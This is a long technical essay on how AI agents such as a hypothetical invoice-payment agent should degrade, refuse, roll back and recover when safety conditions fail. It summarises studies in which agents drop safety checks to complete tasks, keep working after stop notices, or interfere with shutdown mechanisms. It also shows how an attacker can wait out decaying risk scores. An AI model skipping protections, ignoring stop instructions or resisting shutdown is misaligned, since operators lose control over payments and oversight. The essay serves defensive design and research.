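An agent should stop delegating when its owner cannot establish what the other agent guarantees. At level 2, the company can't verify the outside agent's identity, so the gateway blocks calls to it. This keeps company data from reaching an unknown recipient and prevents unverified answers from affecting payments. But the agent can then pay only suppliers already in the company's records, and new suppliers have to wait.

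In a ConSert, this would be a demand without a matching guarantee, but agents rarely come with such certificates. Many communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for exchanging tasks between agents from different firms. Each agent publishes a card with its name, skills and security requirements. The Agentic AI Foundation says that a caller using A2A can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plans. A signature on the card can confirm who issued it, but it isn't evidence that the agent works well.

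The outside agent may also pass the work on to someone else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that each agent monitor the agents it delegates to and send its own caller a signed report on them. The invoice company would then have to trust the outside agent's monitoring, which an independent body could certify.

Tomašev and colleagues would also allow delegation only where the caller can verify the result precisely. The company could delegate an address lookup, for example, if it can compare the answer with an official register. Before delegating a judgement about whether a supplier is reliable, it would have to break the judgement into smaller questions that it can check.

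### When the invoice agent declines work

An agent should decline work when its service level no longer supports what the caller needs. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the invoice agent to pay a €2,000 deposit at seven in the evening. The approver has left, so the invoice agent is at level 4 and can only draft the payment. Refusing prevents an unapproved payment and keeps the purchasing agent from relying on money that nobody has sent. It mainly disadvantages the caller, whose order may lapse overnight.

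It would be worse if the invoice agent saved a draft and reported the task as complete. The purchasing agent might then tell the seller that the deposit was on its way.

Language models do not refuse reliably. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may be reluctant to reject a request because models tend to please whoever instructs them. In a long delegation chain, each agent may forward a request without questioning it, so a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the last agent uncorrected. The gateway should therefore issue any refusal based on the current service level, and the model should only explain it.

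### What a useful refusal contains

If the purchasing agent learns only that the payment was refused, it may retry every minute, try another agent, or abandon an order that it could have saved. It can choose sensibly if the refusal contains four facts:

- **The level now offered:** the invoice agent can draft payments but not make them.
- **The unmet condition:** no approver is on duty.
- **Whether this is temporary:** the approver is due back at eight in the morning.
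- **What has already happened:** the agent has saved a draft and sent no money.

It can be expensive for an agent to refuse the rest of a task without reporting what it has already done. Suppose a purchasing agent asks another agent to pay two deposits, and the approver leaves after the first has gone out. If the second agent refuses to continue but doesn't mention the first payment, the purchasing agent may ask a third agent to make both, and one seller will receive the deposit twice.

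The return time is only an estimate. The purchasing agent has to ask again in the morning, and the gateway then has to recheck every condition.

Naming the unmet condition can also help an attacker. A fraudster who learns that screening is down knows when to send a false invoice. The company can give its own agents the exact reason and tell outsiders only that payments are unavailable. Under the A2A specification, authorization error responses should similarly indicate the missing permission without revealing sensitive information about resources the caller cannot access.

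### What the Agent2Agent protocol can express

A2A gives every task a state. In version 1.0, three states can express some form of refusal or pause:

| State | Meaning | Can the same task continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task, at the start or later | No | A payment request arrives at level 4 |
| Input required | The agent needs more input | Yes, after a new message | The purchase order number is missing |
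| Authorization required | The agent needs a credential or permission | Yes, once it has one | A level 3 payment awaits the approver |

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the A2A protocol's data format, defines a task's status as a state, a message and a time. The status has no dedicated field for the service level offered, the unmet condition or the expected duration. The agent can put these facts in the message, but the A2A specification forbids treating messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information, because a caller that loses its connection may miss some messages. A server may suggest when to retry after an error, but the protocol has no equivalent for a rejected task.

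Work that an agent did before rejecting a task is easier to report. A2A attaches outputs to their task as "artifacts", which the caller can still fetch after the rejection. AG2's client software responds to a rejection by raising an error that includes the final task with its status, history and artifacts.

None of the states means that the agent can do part of the job. The closest is "input required", which lets the invoice agent pause the task, offer to draft the payment, and wait for the purchasing agent to accept or decline. If the invoice agent rejected the task instead, the purchasing agent would have to open a new one, because a rejected task accepts no further messages.

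Companies can add the missing fields through an extension, A2A's mechanism for attaching extra structured data, but both sides must agree on what the fields mean. If the invoice agent puts its refusal record in an artifact, the purchasing agent can retrieve it after a lost connection.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a request for permission can travel along the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can decide, but A2A by design doesn't specify what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If another firm's agent requested the payment, the person who answers might work for that firm. The invoice company should therefore send the request to its own approver and limit any approval to one exact payment.

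Software can also report different states as the same one. Corti, a vendor of agent software, reports both "rejected" and "authorization required" as "failed" to callers that use its REST interface, with an explanation in the message. A caller that reads only the state would give up on a payment that was only awaiting approval, and might arrange it elsewhere. Corti also uses "rejected" when a customer has too few credits, so "rejected" alone does not show that a safety condition has failed.

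### The lowest level in the chain

An agent that may not perform an action could ask a more trusted agent to perform it. AWS closes this route in its scheme of earned permissions by running a delegated action at the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. If the agents have tiers t₁ to tₙ, then

tier of the action = min(t₁, …, tₙ)

AWS's tiers rise from T1 (read and list only) to T4 (full access). Suppose the invoice agent, at T4, asks the outside agent, at T3, to update a supplier's account number in a shared directory, and the outside agent passes the job to a new agent at T1. The update is limited to the lowest of the three tiers, T1, so the new agent may read the directory but not change it. This limit applies only to the update, so the invoice agent can still pay other suppliers at T4, and the outside agent keeps T3 for its other work.

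The invoice table numbers its levels in the opposite order, with level 1 as full service, so the rule there selects the largest number. A chain of agents at levels 1, 2 and 4 would run the action at level 4.

The order of the agents makes no difference. If the new agent at T1 asks the invoice agent at T4 to make a payment, the payment also runs at T1, and the gateway blocks it.

For permissions that cannot be ranked, the equivalent rule allows only what every agent in the chain may do:

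P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Here Pᵢ is the set of actions agent i may take. If one agent may read invoices and make payments, and another may read invoices and send email, the two together may only read invoices. Tomašev and colleagues propose a related measure called privilege attenuation, in which each agent passes on only the permissions that the subtask requires. This works only if the receiving agent uses those permissions for the task instead of its own broader ones.

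Both rules limit what agents may do, but they do not cover how far to trust their answers. An agent at T1 may read a directory and return the wrong account number. If the invoice agent then pays that account in a separate action, the payment runs at T4. The company should count an agent as part of the chain whenever its answer determines the payee or the amount, unless someone has checked the answer against the company's records. If the outside agent does not disclose which agents it used, the company has to assume the lowest tier.

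### How one weak service affects many agents

Under this stricter rule, a single weak service can degrade every agent that relies on it. Suppose four of the company's agents use the same screening service, which is down 1% of the time. All four are degraded together for about 88 hours a year. If each had its own service with the same failure rate, and the failures were independent, all four would be degraded together for less than a second a year. However, at least one would be degraded for about 345 hours a year, so separate services cause more frequent but smaller disruptions.

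An outage of the screening service can affect agents that never use it. All four agents may send their work to the same approver, who then runs out of time. The invoice agent drops to level 4 and starts declining deposits for the purchasing agent, which then can't complete its orders even though all its own tools work.

Research on cascades among language-model agents has focused on wrong answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "cascading reliability failure" (2026), which begins when one agent accepts another's error as valid input. The error can then spread unnoticed, with broader consequences at each step. A refusal is easier to notice, and it leaves the company with less service, whereas an undetected error could cost it money.

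*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) cites a study called Medsentry, which found that medical agents sharing a common pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascading errors. Decentralised arrangements absorbed local errors before they spread. This favours limiting what agents share, but refusals may spread differently from errors.

Researchers could adapt two existing experimental designs to measure this. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses 500 runs, half with two agents in a row and half with three. Each agent receives the original question and all earlier answers, and the researchers score every answer separately for unsupported claims to see whether later agents correct or repeat errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) compares normal and disturbed runs of the same task in six multi-agent workflows. It measures how much each agent's input and output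 change, then combines these local responses to predict how vulnerable the whole system is. A company could run the same comparison with a refusal as the disturbance and count the tasks that stop. No one appears to have run such an experiment on service levels.

### Keeping the restriction small

The company can reduce a cascade by accepting either of two screening services, so that the condition S becomes S₁ ∨ S₂. If each service is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for one. The gain shrinks if both services depend on the same cloud provider or the same data. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among the agents available for delegation makes failures more correlated. The company also has to be willing to share its payees' names with another firm.

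Another remedy is to split the task. *Dittany* (2026), a framework for repairing failed multi-agent runs, notes that a failed run can contain useful work that the fault did not affect. The company could similarly let the invoice agent pay suppliers that passed screening earlier that day and send only the others to the approver. If 100 of the day's 240 payments already have a valid screening result, checking the remaining 140 would take seven hours, which is exactly the time the approver has. The company would first have to apply its condition to each payee's result instead of the service as a whole, and state how long a result stays valid.

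The company can also do the work itself, for example by screening payees against a local copy of official sanctions lists during an outage. The copy would not include fraudsters known only to the outside service, so local screening supports a weaker guarantee and needs its own service level. For simple, low-risk tasks, local work may be better even when every service is available, because Tomašev and colleagues point out that negotiating and checking a delegation can take more effort than the task is worth.

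### Withdrawing and reassigning work

Tomašev and colleagues list events that should make an agent reconsider work it has delegated. Some are external, such as a changed or cancelled task, an outage, a more urgent job or a security alarm. Others concern the agent doing the work, which may be too slow, exceed its budget, fail a check or stop responding.

The response depends mainly on whether the task is reversible. If a reversible subtask fails, the software may reassign it automatically, but if an irreversible and critical task fails, the software must stop it at once or call a person. For example, if the outside agent does not answer an address lookup, the invoice agent can ask another agent. If the outside agent does not answer a payment request, it may already have sent the money, and a second agent could pay again. Cancelling the first request does not remove this risk, because A2A does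 not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed.

The contract can name a backup agent, with a deadline after which the task and its payment pass to the backup automatically. Tomašev and colleagues also want contracts to compensate an agent for cancelled work. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system should invalidate its active access tokens along the whole delegation chain. With frequent reassignment, a task can bounce between barely qualified agents, or one failure can overload the other agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and rising fees to discourage this.

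These are design proposals, and some of the incentives could discourage safe refusals. In one arrangement, an agent that defaults on a task may have to pay the extra cost of replacing it. If the contract treats an honest refusal as a default, the agent's owner has a reason to accept work that the agent's current service level does not support. Reputation scores can instead encourage too many refusals, because an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would let the parties renegotiate after unforeseen events. The invoice company could go further and waive penalties if the agent refuses promptly, before starting the work, and names a condition that the caller can verify.

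## Changing level in the middle of a task

A safety condition can fail while the invoice agent is halfway through a payment. The company then has to stop the agent from finishing the job without the missing protection. It also has to deal with whatever the agent has already started.

### Keeping the task and dropping the protection

An agent that looks for another way to finish its task may skip a safety check that cannot run. *The Detour Is the Danger* measured how often this happens. Seven language models worked on twelve task templates that required them to copy a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. The researchers did 756 runs, some with all services working, some with faults injected at random, and some with faults in the protective service. They judged each run by the resulting files, uploads and queries, not by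 the agent's own account.

When the protective service failed, agents dropped the protection and went ahead in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally. With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247. Part of this gap arises because agents encountered faults at different rates in the two conditions. Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where they dropped the protection, so a company that only checks whether its invoices get paid would notice nothing wrong.

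Protection was also missing in 84 of the 251 runs without an injected fault, because some models skipped the check from the start. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing protective service, it had worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with such a failure. The seven models tested do not include the strongest ones available in late 2026, so these rates may not apply to the strongest models.

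Telling the agent about the failure more clearly does not reliably help. In a follow-up with four models and 1,296 runs, some agents received authentic confirmation from a tool that the protection was missing, but kept planning unprotected operations in 68 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection more often when the service could fail repeatedly, in 20 of 36 runs when it could fail three times compared with 7 of 36 when it could fail once. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

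### Holding the requirement outside the agent's plan

The paper's remedy, a program called ARGUS, leaves the agent free to change its plan but keeps the safety requirements where the agent cannot change them. The operator writes the requirements for each kind of action in advance. For an action a in the current state s, let O(a, s) be the requirements that apply. The outstanding ones are

U = {o in O(a, s) : no valid evidence for o}

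and ARGUS allows the action only if U is empty. A failed scan leaves its requirement in U, whatever the agent decides to do next. Evidence counts only for the thing it describes, so a scan of a document becomes invalid when someone edits the document.

When the agent proposes another plan, ARGUS first tries it in isolation, for example on copies of the files. The order of steps matters in this trial, because a copy made after a file is changed does not preserve the original. If the plan passes, ARGUS checks the conditions again immediately before each real action, because a permission or a file may have changed since the trial.

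The researchers tested ARGUS in 864 further runs with four models. One third of the runs had no enforcement, and all 97 violations occurred in those runs. None occurred in the 576 scheduled runs with enforcement. The researchers note that a gate through which every action passes should produce zero violations, and zero in 576 runs does not prove that the true rate is zero. ARGUS does not cover tools that bypass it.

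Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. ARGUS can also give the agent guidance by identifying the outstanding requirement and suggesting acceptable ways to meet it, which helped some models much more than others. With a failing protective service, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when ARGUS only blocked and 21 of 33 when it also gave guidance. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly all its tasks with blocking alone, and Qwen Plus gained little. The trial of alternative plans probably contributed less than the guidance, since agents executed only 21 such plans in the experiment.

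The invoice company can state its requirements the way ARGUS does. If the rule is "call the screening service", the agent can't comply when that service is down, but it could use a second approved service to satisfy the rule "this payee has passed an approved screening".

Rechecking authority just before each action takes effect also prevents an agent from carrying out a plan approved before its level dropped. In a scripted test that included a small payment ledger, a version of ARGUS that treated permissions as fixed for the session allowed all 112 operations whose authority had changed or could no longer be confirmed. A version that rechecked authority before each operation rejected all of them.

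### Agents that continue after a stop instruction

The company might simply ask the agent to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested this on a harmless task, a server health check. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop and report what it had done. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the check.

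In half of those trials, the notice appeared in the output of a command, and the agents never mentioned it. Ignoring instructions found in tool output is often right, since an attacker could have written them. In the other half, the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it all 20 times but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the notice only in command output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

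In a second task with six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials when the notice was only a request to stop. When the harness detected the notice and ended the loop itself, agents stopped in all 120 trials. This follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn. The result confirms that the mechanism worked with all six models, but the mechanism would not stop an agent running outside that harness.

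Other experiments had mixed results. Munirathinam cites work by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, some even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated scenarios and found that failures to respond properly to an interruption were among the less common kinds of unsafe behaviour. Agents more often trusted misleading information or drifted from their goal during a long task.

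The company therefore needs a way to halt the agent that does not depend on the model's cooperation. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the program around the model is ordinary software, which the company can halt by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. But because this can be done at any moment, it can interrupt a task at a bad time.

### How a stop can cause a double payment

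Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier €4,000 in four steps:

1. The gateway checks the payment.
2. The gateway sends it to the bank.
3. The bank transfers the money and replies.
4. The agent marks the invoice as paid.

At two in the afternoon the screening service fails, and the company halts the agent between the third step and the fourth, after it has paid an invoice but before the accounts show the payment. When the agent resumes the next morning, it finds the invoice still open and pays it again, and each payment looks correct by itself.

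To prevent duplicates, banks and other services often carry out a request only once if it arrives twice with the same reference number. This works for conventional programs, which send the same request when they retry. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that a language model writes the request anew and may invent a new reference, in which case the bank treats the retry as a new payment. In their experiment with a simulated bank, the agent made a duplicate payment in all 10 trials that restored it to a point before the payment, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. They also found that none of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

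The gateway should therefore create the reference. It can compute it from facts that stay the same on every attempt:

reference = h(supplier, invoice number, instalment number)

Here h is a fingerprint like the one the gateway stores with an approval, but without the amount. If the amount were included, an agent that misread it on its second attempt would create a second payment. The bank has to recognise repeated references even if they arrive a day apart.

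The gateway also has to record each action before taking it. If it recorded a payment only after the bank replied, a stop before the reply would leave no record of that payment.

| Last entry in the gateway's record | What may have happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | No money has left | Keep the payment as a draft |
| Sending | The money may or may not have left | Ask the bank about this reference |
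| Confirmed by the bank | The supplier has the money | Mark the invoice as paid |

Restoring saved state can also make a used approval look unused. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an invoice workflow that paid twice on a single approval because the restored state still showed the payment as authorised and unpaid. The gateway can prevent this by keeping its own list of used approvals where a restore cannot change it.

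### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as its files, conversation and memory, and a rollback restores an earlier checkpoint. Lin and colleagues built a harness that saves checkpoints at regular intervals. When it confirms an attack, it restores the latest checkpoint and lowers the agent's level by one step. Restoring the saved memory removes any false information planted since that checkpoint. The tools in their study were simulated, so the rollback could restore the whole environment. In a real deployment, a rollback restores only what the company controls and leaves the bank's records as they are.

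Some designs take account of this limit. *DART* (2026) describes a system that looks for the latest checkpoint it can safely restore. It will not roll back past an irreversible action, or past work that another part of the system has built on. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) mentions Crab, which gives a restored agent the stored responses to its earlier actions so that it does not repeat those actions. Zheng and colleagues propose comparing each new call with a log of irreversible ones. The software would return the old result if the call means the same as an earlier one, and otherwise block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They had not yet built this, and the comparison would depend on a language model, which can make mistakes.

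*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It also notes that a payment or a sent message often cannot be literally undone.

### Undoing work with compensating actions

A compensating action is a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. Database researchers developed the idea in 1987 under the name "saga". A long job consists of steps T₁ to Tₙ, and each step has a compensating action C₁ to Cₙ. If the job fails after step k, the software runs

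Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁

The order is reversed because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records every tool call an agent makes in a log outside the model. After a failure, the software first tries the call again, then asks a language model for an alternative tool, and finally undoes the completed steps in reverse order. On customer-service tasks, agents with this software succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 45% to 90% for the same kind of agent without it. Declining a task without leaving anything half done could count as success.

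In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking was rigged to fail, so the agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new software succeeded in two of three runs and the plain agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that agents can fail to undo even two bookings.

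Undoing too much work is also a risk. Perera and colleagues compared their software with SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the work and its compensations (the actions that undo earlier steps) in advance. On one task that could not be completed, with the usual limits removed, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the original might behave differently.

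Perera and colleagues' design would need two changes for the invoice agent. If the software finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects. For a bank transfer, the safe assumption is that an action without a known compensation is irreversible. The agent may also lose a protection in the search for an alternative tool, so every alternative has to pass the gateway's checks for the current level.

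### Holding back actions until the task is checked

The company has less to undo if fewer actions take effect early. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent work on a private copy of its files and holds outgoing actions, such as messages, in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the software examines the whole task and either makes the changes permanent and releases the outbox, or discards both.

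Cordon catches problems that no single call reveals, such as a summary containing a password that the agent read three steps earlier. In 45 risky workflows, an agent without protection carried out a forbidden action every time. Chen and colleagues' versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the 45 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Rolling back took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 checks. These rollbacks covered only local changes. Once Cordon has released an outside action, the company can only compensate for it.

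An outbox makes a change of level much easier. If the invoice agent drops to level 4 while five payments are in the outbox, the payments become drafts and nobody has to recall any money. But the agent cannot use the result of an action that has not happened yet. For example, it cannot send a supplier the bank's confirmation number until the payment has left the outbox.

### What cannot be undone

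Undoing an action often has a deadline or leaves some effects in place. *NaSh* (2025), a design for controlling a computer in ordinary language, suggests that every service should state with its response whether the caller can undo the action and until when. Some services would reverse the action but keep the fee. If one service relies on others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole chain. The table applies this idea to the invoice agent.

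| Action | How the company can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Delete it | Nothing, unless someone has acted on it |
| Scheduling a payment | Cancel it before the bank's deadline | A supplier who expects the money |
| Completing a transfer | Ask the recipient to return the money | A loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Emailing a supplier | Send a correction | The supplier has read the first message |
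| Sending data to an outside agent | Ask for its deletion | Copies the company cannot see |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes writing the compensation into the same rule that permits the action. A rule that lets the agent schedule payments would also specify how to cancel them. The company must then identify, before any failure, which permitted actions have no compensation. The paper adds that reversal becomes harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's change may disturb another's.

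The agent can also lack permission to carry out the compensation at the new level. At level 4 the invoice agent has no bank tool, so it cannot cancel a payment that it scheduled at level 1. Restoring the tool would defeat the restriction, particularly if the agent lost access because the bank had changed the tool. Instead, the gateway can keep a separate function that only cancels payments, or an employee can call the bank.

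### When stopping is itself harmful

Some tasks pass through states that are worse than either the beginning or the end. Suppose a supplier has moved to a new bank, and the agent has updated the account number in the accounting system but not yet in the payment system. If it stops there, the next payment may go to the closed account. Munirathinam proposes that an agent told to halt in such a case may complete only the smallest step that reaches a safe state, and must then report what it did and return control. Under this rule, the agent may not continue just because the task is incomplete.

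Whether the second update should go ahead depends on why the level dropped. If the approver has gone home, completing the update does no harm. If the gateway has found suspicious text in the supplier's email, the new account number may be fraudulent, and the first update should be reversed. The agent should not decide this, because the same text may have misled it. Instead, the company can list in advance the few closing steps that the gateway may allow during a switch, and specify which failures make each step unsafe.

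Better still, the company can remove the dangerous intermediate state. If the agent marks the supplier as "on hold" before it changes either number, no payment can go out between the two updates, so the agent can stop at any point. Suppliers may wait longer to be paid, but the company can correct a delay more easily than a payment to the wrong account.

### A procedure for switching

The experiments above test separate parts of a switch, which the procedure below combines for the invoice agent. Suppose the screening service fails at 14:00 with three payments under way. The bank has confirmed payment A, but the accounts do not show it yet. The gateway has sent payment B but received no reply. Payment C is in the outbox.

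1. **Block new irreversible actions.** The gateway stops releasing payments and emails, so C stays where it is. This comes first because the remaining steps take time.
2. **Finish or reverse the actions in progress.** The gateway marks A as paid. It asks the bank about B by its reference number and does not send B again. If the bank has no answer yet, B stays open as "unknown".
3. **Record the state.** The gateway saves a checkpoint and writes a handover note that lists all three payments.
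4. **Apply the new level.** The gateway evaluates the conditions again, since others may have failed in the meantime. If the approver is on duty, the agent enters level 3 and C goes to the approver. Otherwise it enters level 4 and C becomes a draft.
5. **Tell the user and the callers.** Anyone who requested one of the payments learns what has happened to it and what the agent can still do.

The second step needs a time limit, or a bank that never replies could keep the agent between two levels indefinitely. The agent also needs a way to ask the bank about B after losing its payment credential. A separate credential that can only read payment status is enough.

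The handover note should come from the gateway's record, because an agent that has lost track of a payment will leave it out of its own summary. A useful note might read: "Screening has been unavailable since 14:00. Payment A was made and recorded. Payment B was sent but not confirmed, so check with the bank before paying again. Payment C has not been sent and needs approval." The note should also name the employee who has to settle payment B.

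The agent needs this information too. When a step fails, Perera and colleagues' software adds a report to the model's context, listing what failed and what the software reversed. In their example, one agent fails to change a customer's hotel booking, so the software reverses the accompanying flight change. The next agent can see from the report that it should not charge the customer a change fee. Without a report like this, the invoice agent might email a supplier to say that C is on its way.

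Two kinds of failure require a different order. If the company suspects that someone has taken control of the agent or the bank tool, it should revoke the credentials at once and find out about B by telephone. If the gateway fails, it cannot carry out the procedure. The company therefore has to store the gateway's record on another system, where employees can compare it with the bank statement before they pay anything by hand.

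## Returning to full service

Suppose the screening service that failed at 14:00 starts responding again at 16:00. If the gateway restores full service too early, the protection may fail again, but if it waits too long, the approver keeps confirming payments that no longer need human approval. Developers have published three quite different rules for lifting a restriction, and they suit different kinds of failure.

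### Three rules for lifting a restriction

Lin and colleagues designed their harness to restore an agent's tools in stages, so that one detected attack doesn't disable the agent permanently. The harness gives back one tier of tools after a set number of consecutive safe actions. That number was five in their tests, so an agent restricted to reading needed 20 to regain all its tools. When a tier returns, the harness also relaxes the extra checking it introduced after the attack.

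However, an agent that has only reading tools can complete its five safe actions by opening five invoices, which is little evidence of how it will use the tool it gets back. The tests of the harness provide little evidence either, because their simplest agent had at most five steps per task and so had almost no chance to complete five safe actions after an attack.

AWS makes a tier harder to gain than to keep. Engineers call this hysteresis, which means setting a stricter threshold for regaining a level than for losing it. If s is the agent's score and F is the lowest score in the tier, then the agent

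loses the tier when s < F

gains the tier when s ≥ F + 5 throughout a full window of 50 actions

The top tier starts at 91, but an agent needs a score of 96 to enter it. Without this five-point gap, an agent whose score stayed at 91 for a full window would regain the tier and could lose it again after one more wrong payment.

Suppose an agent that normally scores 98 makes 15 wrong payments in a row. Each one lowers its score by half a point, so it drops to 90.5 and loses the top tier. The wrong payments start to leave the 50-action window only after 35 correct actions. The score reaches 96 after 46 correct actions and must stay there for a full window, so the agent returns to the top tier after about 95 actions. An agent that normally scores 95 would never return, although 95 is well inside the top tier.

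If an agent's safety score falls below its minimum, AWS's software also reinstalls the last version of the agent that passed its tests. This removes the cause if the problem came from a recent change to the agent, but it does not help if the bank has changed its tool.

In LoopHarness, Wu and colleagues use a latch, a rule that keeps a restriction in force however much time passes. The latch engages only when the software finds a definite violation, such as forged information about where a task came from, tampered memory, an altered tool description, or rejected work submitted again. A high risk score alone does not engage it. The software stores the risk value in an authenticated record, so restarting the agent or restoring its memory does not clear the restriction.

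| Scheme | When the restriction lifts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | One tier after each run of safe actions | Harmless actions count as evidence |
| AWS | After a full window at least 5 points above the tier's floor | Old evidence leaves the window |
| Wu and colleagues | Never, once the latch has engaged | Work stays blocked after the cause has gone |

### The argument against recovery by waiting

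Wu and colleagues show why giving evidence less weight as it ages fails against an attacker who can wait. Many systems do this on the assumption that a long quiet period means the danger has passed.

Suppose evidence of size r arrives, the software blocks a task while the retained risk is at least t, and the risk shrinks by a factor g in each round without new evidence. After k quiet rounds the retained risk is gᵏ r. The block lifts as soon as

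gᵏ r < t

Taking logarithms gives k > log(r/t) / log(1/g), and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is

k* = floor(log(r/t) / log(1/g)) + 1

With r = 0.8, t = 0.5 and g = 0.7, the fraction is about 1.32, so the block lifts after two rounds. The retained risk is 0.56 after the first round and 0.392 after the second.

The waiting time does not depend on how long the agent runs. An attacker who knows the settings can calculate it, wait, and then try the blocked action in every later round. Slower decay only delays this. With g = 0.99, the attacker would wait 47 rounds, which may not be long for an agent that works day and night. If r is less than t/g, about 0.71 in this example, the block lifts after one round, just as it would if the software kept no memory of the evidence.

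Wu and colleagues tested the prediction in simulated episodes of ten rounds. Evidence of size 0.8 arrived early, then one, two or four quiet rounds passed before the task that the evidence should have blocked. They ran 200 attack episodes for each combination of rule and number of quiet rounds, and changed only the rule for retaining risk.

| Rule | Attack success after one quiet round | After two | After four |
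|---|---|---|---|
| No retained risk | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decay | 0.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Latch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In matching episodes without the evidence, the agent completed the same task 95.5% to 97.5% of the time under every rule, so the latch did not interfere with the task when nothing had triggered it.

The formula predicts exactly this change between one and two quiet rounds, so the result confirms that the software follows the formula. It doesn't measure how often real attackers wait. The researchers used one random seed, one assignment of models to roles, and a simulator instead of real services. Even with the latch, evidence from actions that break none of the fixed rules decays, so an attacker who raises suspicion without committing a definite violation can still wait for the block to lift.

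The other two recovery rules have a similar weakness, although Wu and colleagues did not test them in this experiment. Lin and colleagues' rule makes the attacker wait for five safe actions per tier. AWS's rule makes the wait longer, but enough ordinary work still erases a low score caused by an attack.

### The price of a latch

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker whose only aim was to trigger the latch. The attack reduced the share of episodes in which the agent could carry out every task from 100% to 0.0%. The agent may still have completed some tasks in each episode, but at least one always remained blocked. Without LoopHarness's outer controls, the share under the same attack was 100%.

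LoopHarness had no way to clear the latch. It also recorded no escalation to an operator in these episodes, because the retained risk was high enough to block tasks but below the threshold that halts the agent. A company could therefore have an agent that refuses part of its work indefinitely, with nobody assigned to find out why.

This lets an attacker who can trigger the latch with one email hold up the invoice company's payments without stealing anything. Wu and colleagues conclude that a latch needs an explicit clearance, which is an authenticated decision to lift the restriction for a stated scope. They also warn that a system that halts and escalates needs staff to answer the escalation.

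### An outage that has ended and suspected tampering

Waiting is weak evidence against an attacker because an attacker can stay quiet on purpose. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives

odds of an attacker after the quiet period = odds before × P(quiet if an attacker is waiting) / P(quiet if there is no attacker)

A patient attacker produces the same quiet as no attacker at all, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

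An ordinary outage is different because the service's failures don't depend on whether it is being tested. The gateway can send the screening service ten test requests. If the service still failed half of its requests at random, its chance of passing all ten would be 1 in 1,024. Ten successes are therefore good evidence that the service is working again, and the gateway can mark the condition as met without asking anyone. It should mark the condition as unmet after fewer failures, perhaps two, so that an unstable service doesn't repeatedly switch the agent between service levels. The gateway also has to check the service's version, since the provider may have fixed the fault by installing a new one.

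For the invoice agent, this leads to different rules for different causes:

| Why the level dropped | What ends the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Screening had an outage | Ten successful tests on an approved version | The gateway |
| The approver went home | An authorised approver signs in | The gateway |
| The bank announced a new version of its tool | The company tests and approves it | The employee responsible for the tool |
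| Someone altered the bank tool without notice | An investigation and a clearance | Security staff |
| An invoice contained hidden instructions | An investigation and a clearance | Security staff |

Some failures fit either category. If the outside agent's signature has expired, its owner may have forgotten to renew it, but a signature made with an unknown key suggests an impostor. When the company cannot tell which has happened, it should use the latch, even though it will then have to investigate some harmless failures.

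When service returns after even an ordinary outage, the gateway has to check whether each held payment is still permitted and whether the bank has already made it. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) treat these as separate obligations in *Permission to Retry*. In their scripted tests, software that rechecked permission before a retry passed 36 histories, software that relied on the saved permission passed 30, and software that retried under the same reference number passed 31. Reusing the reference number therefore prevents some errors but does not establish that the payment is still allowed.

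### Who may give a clearance

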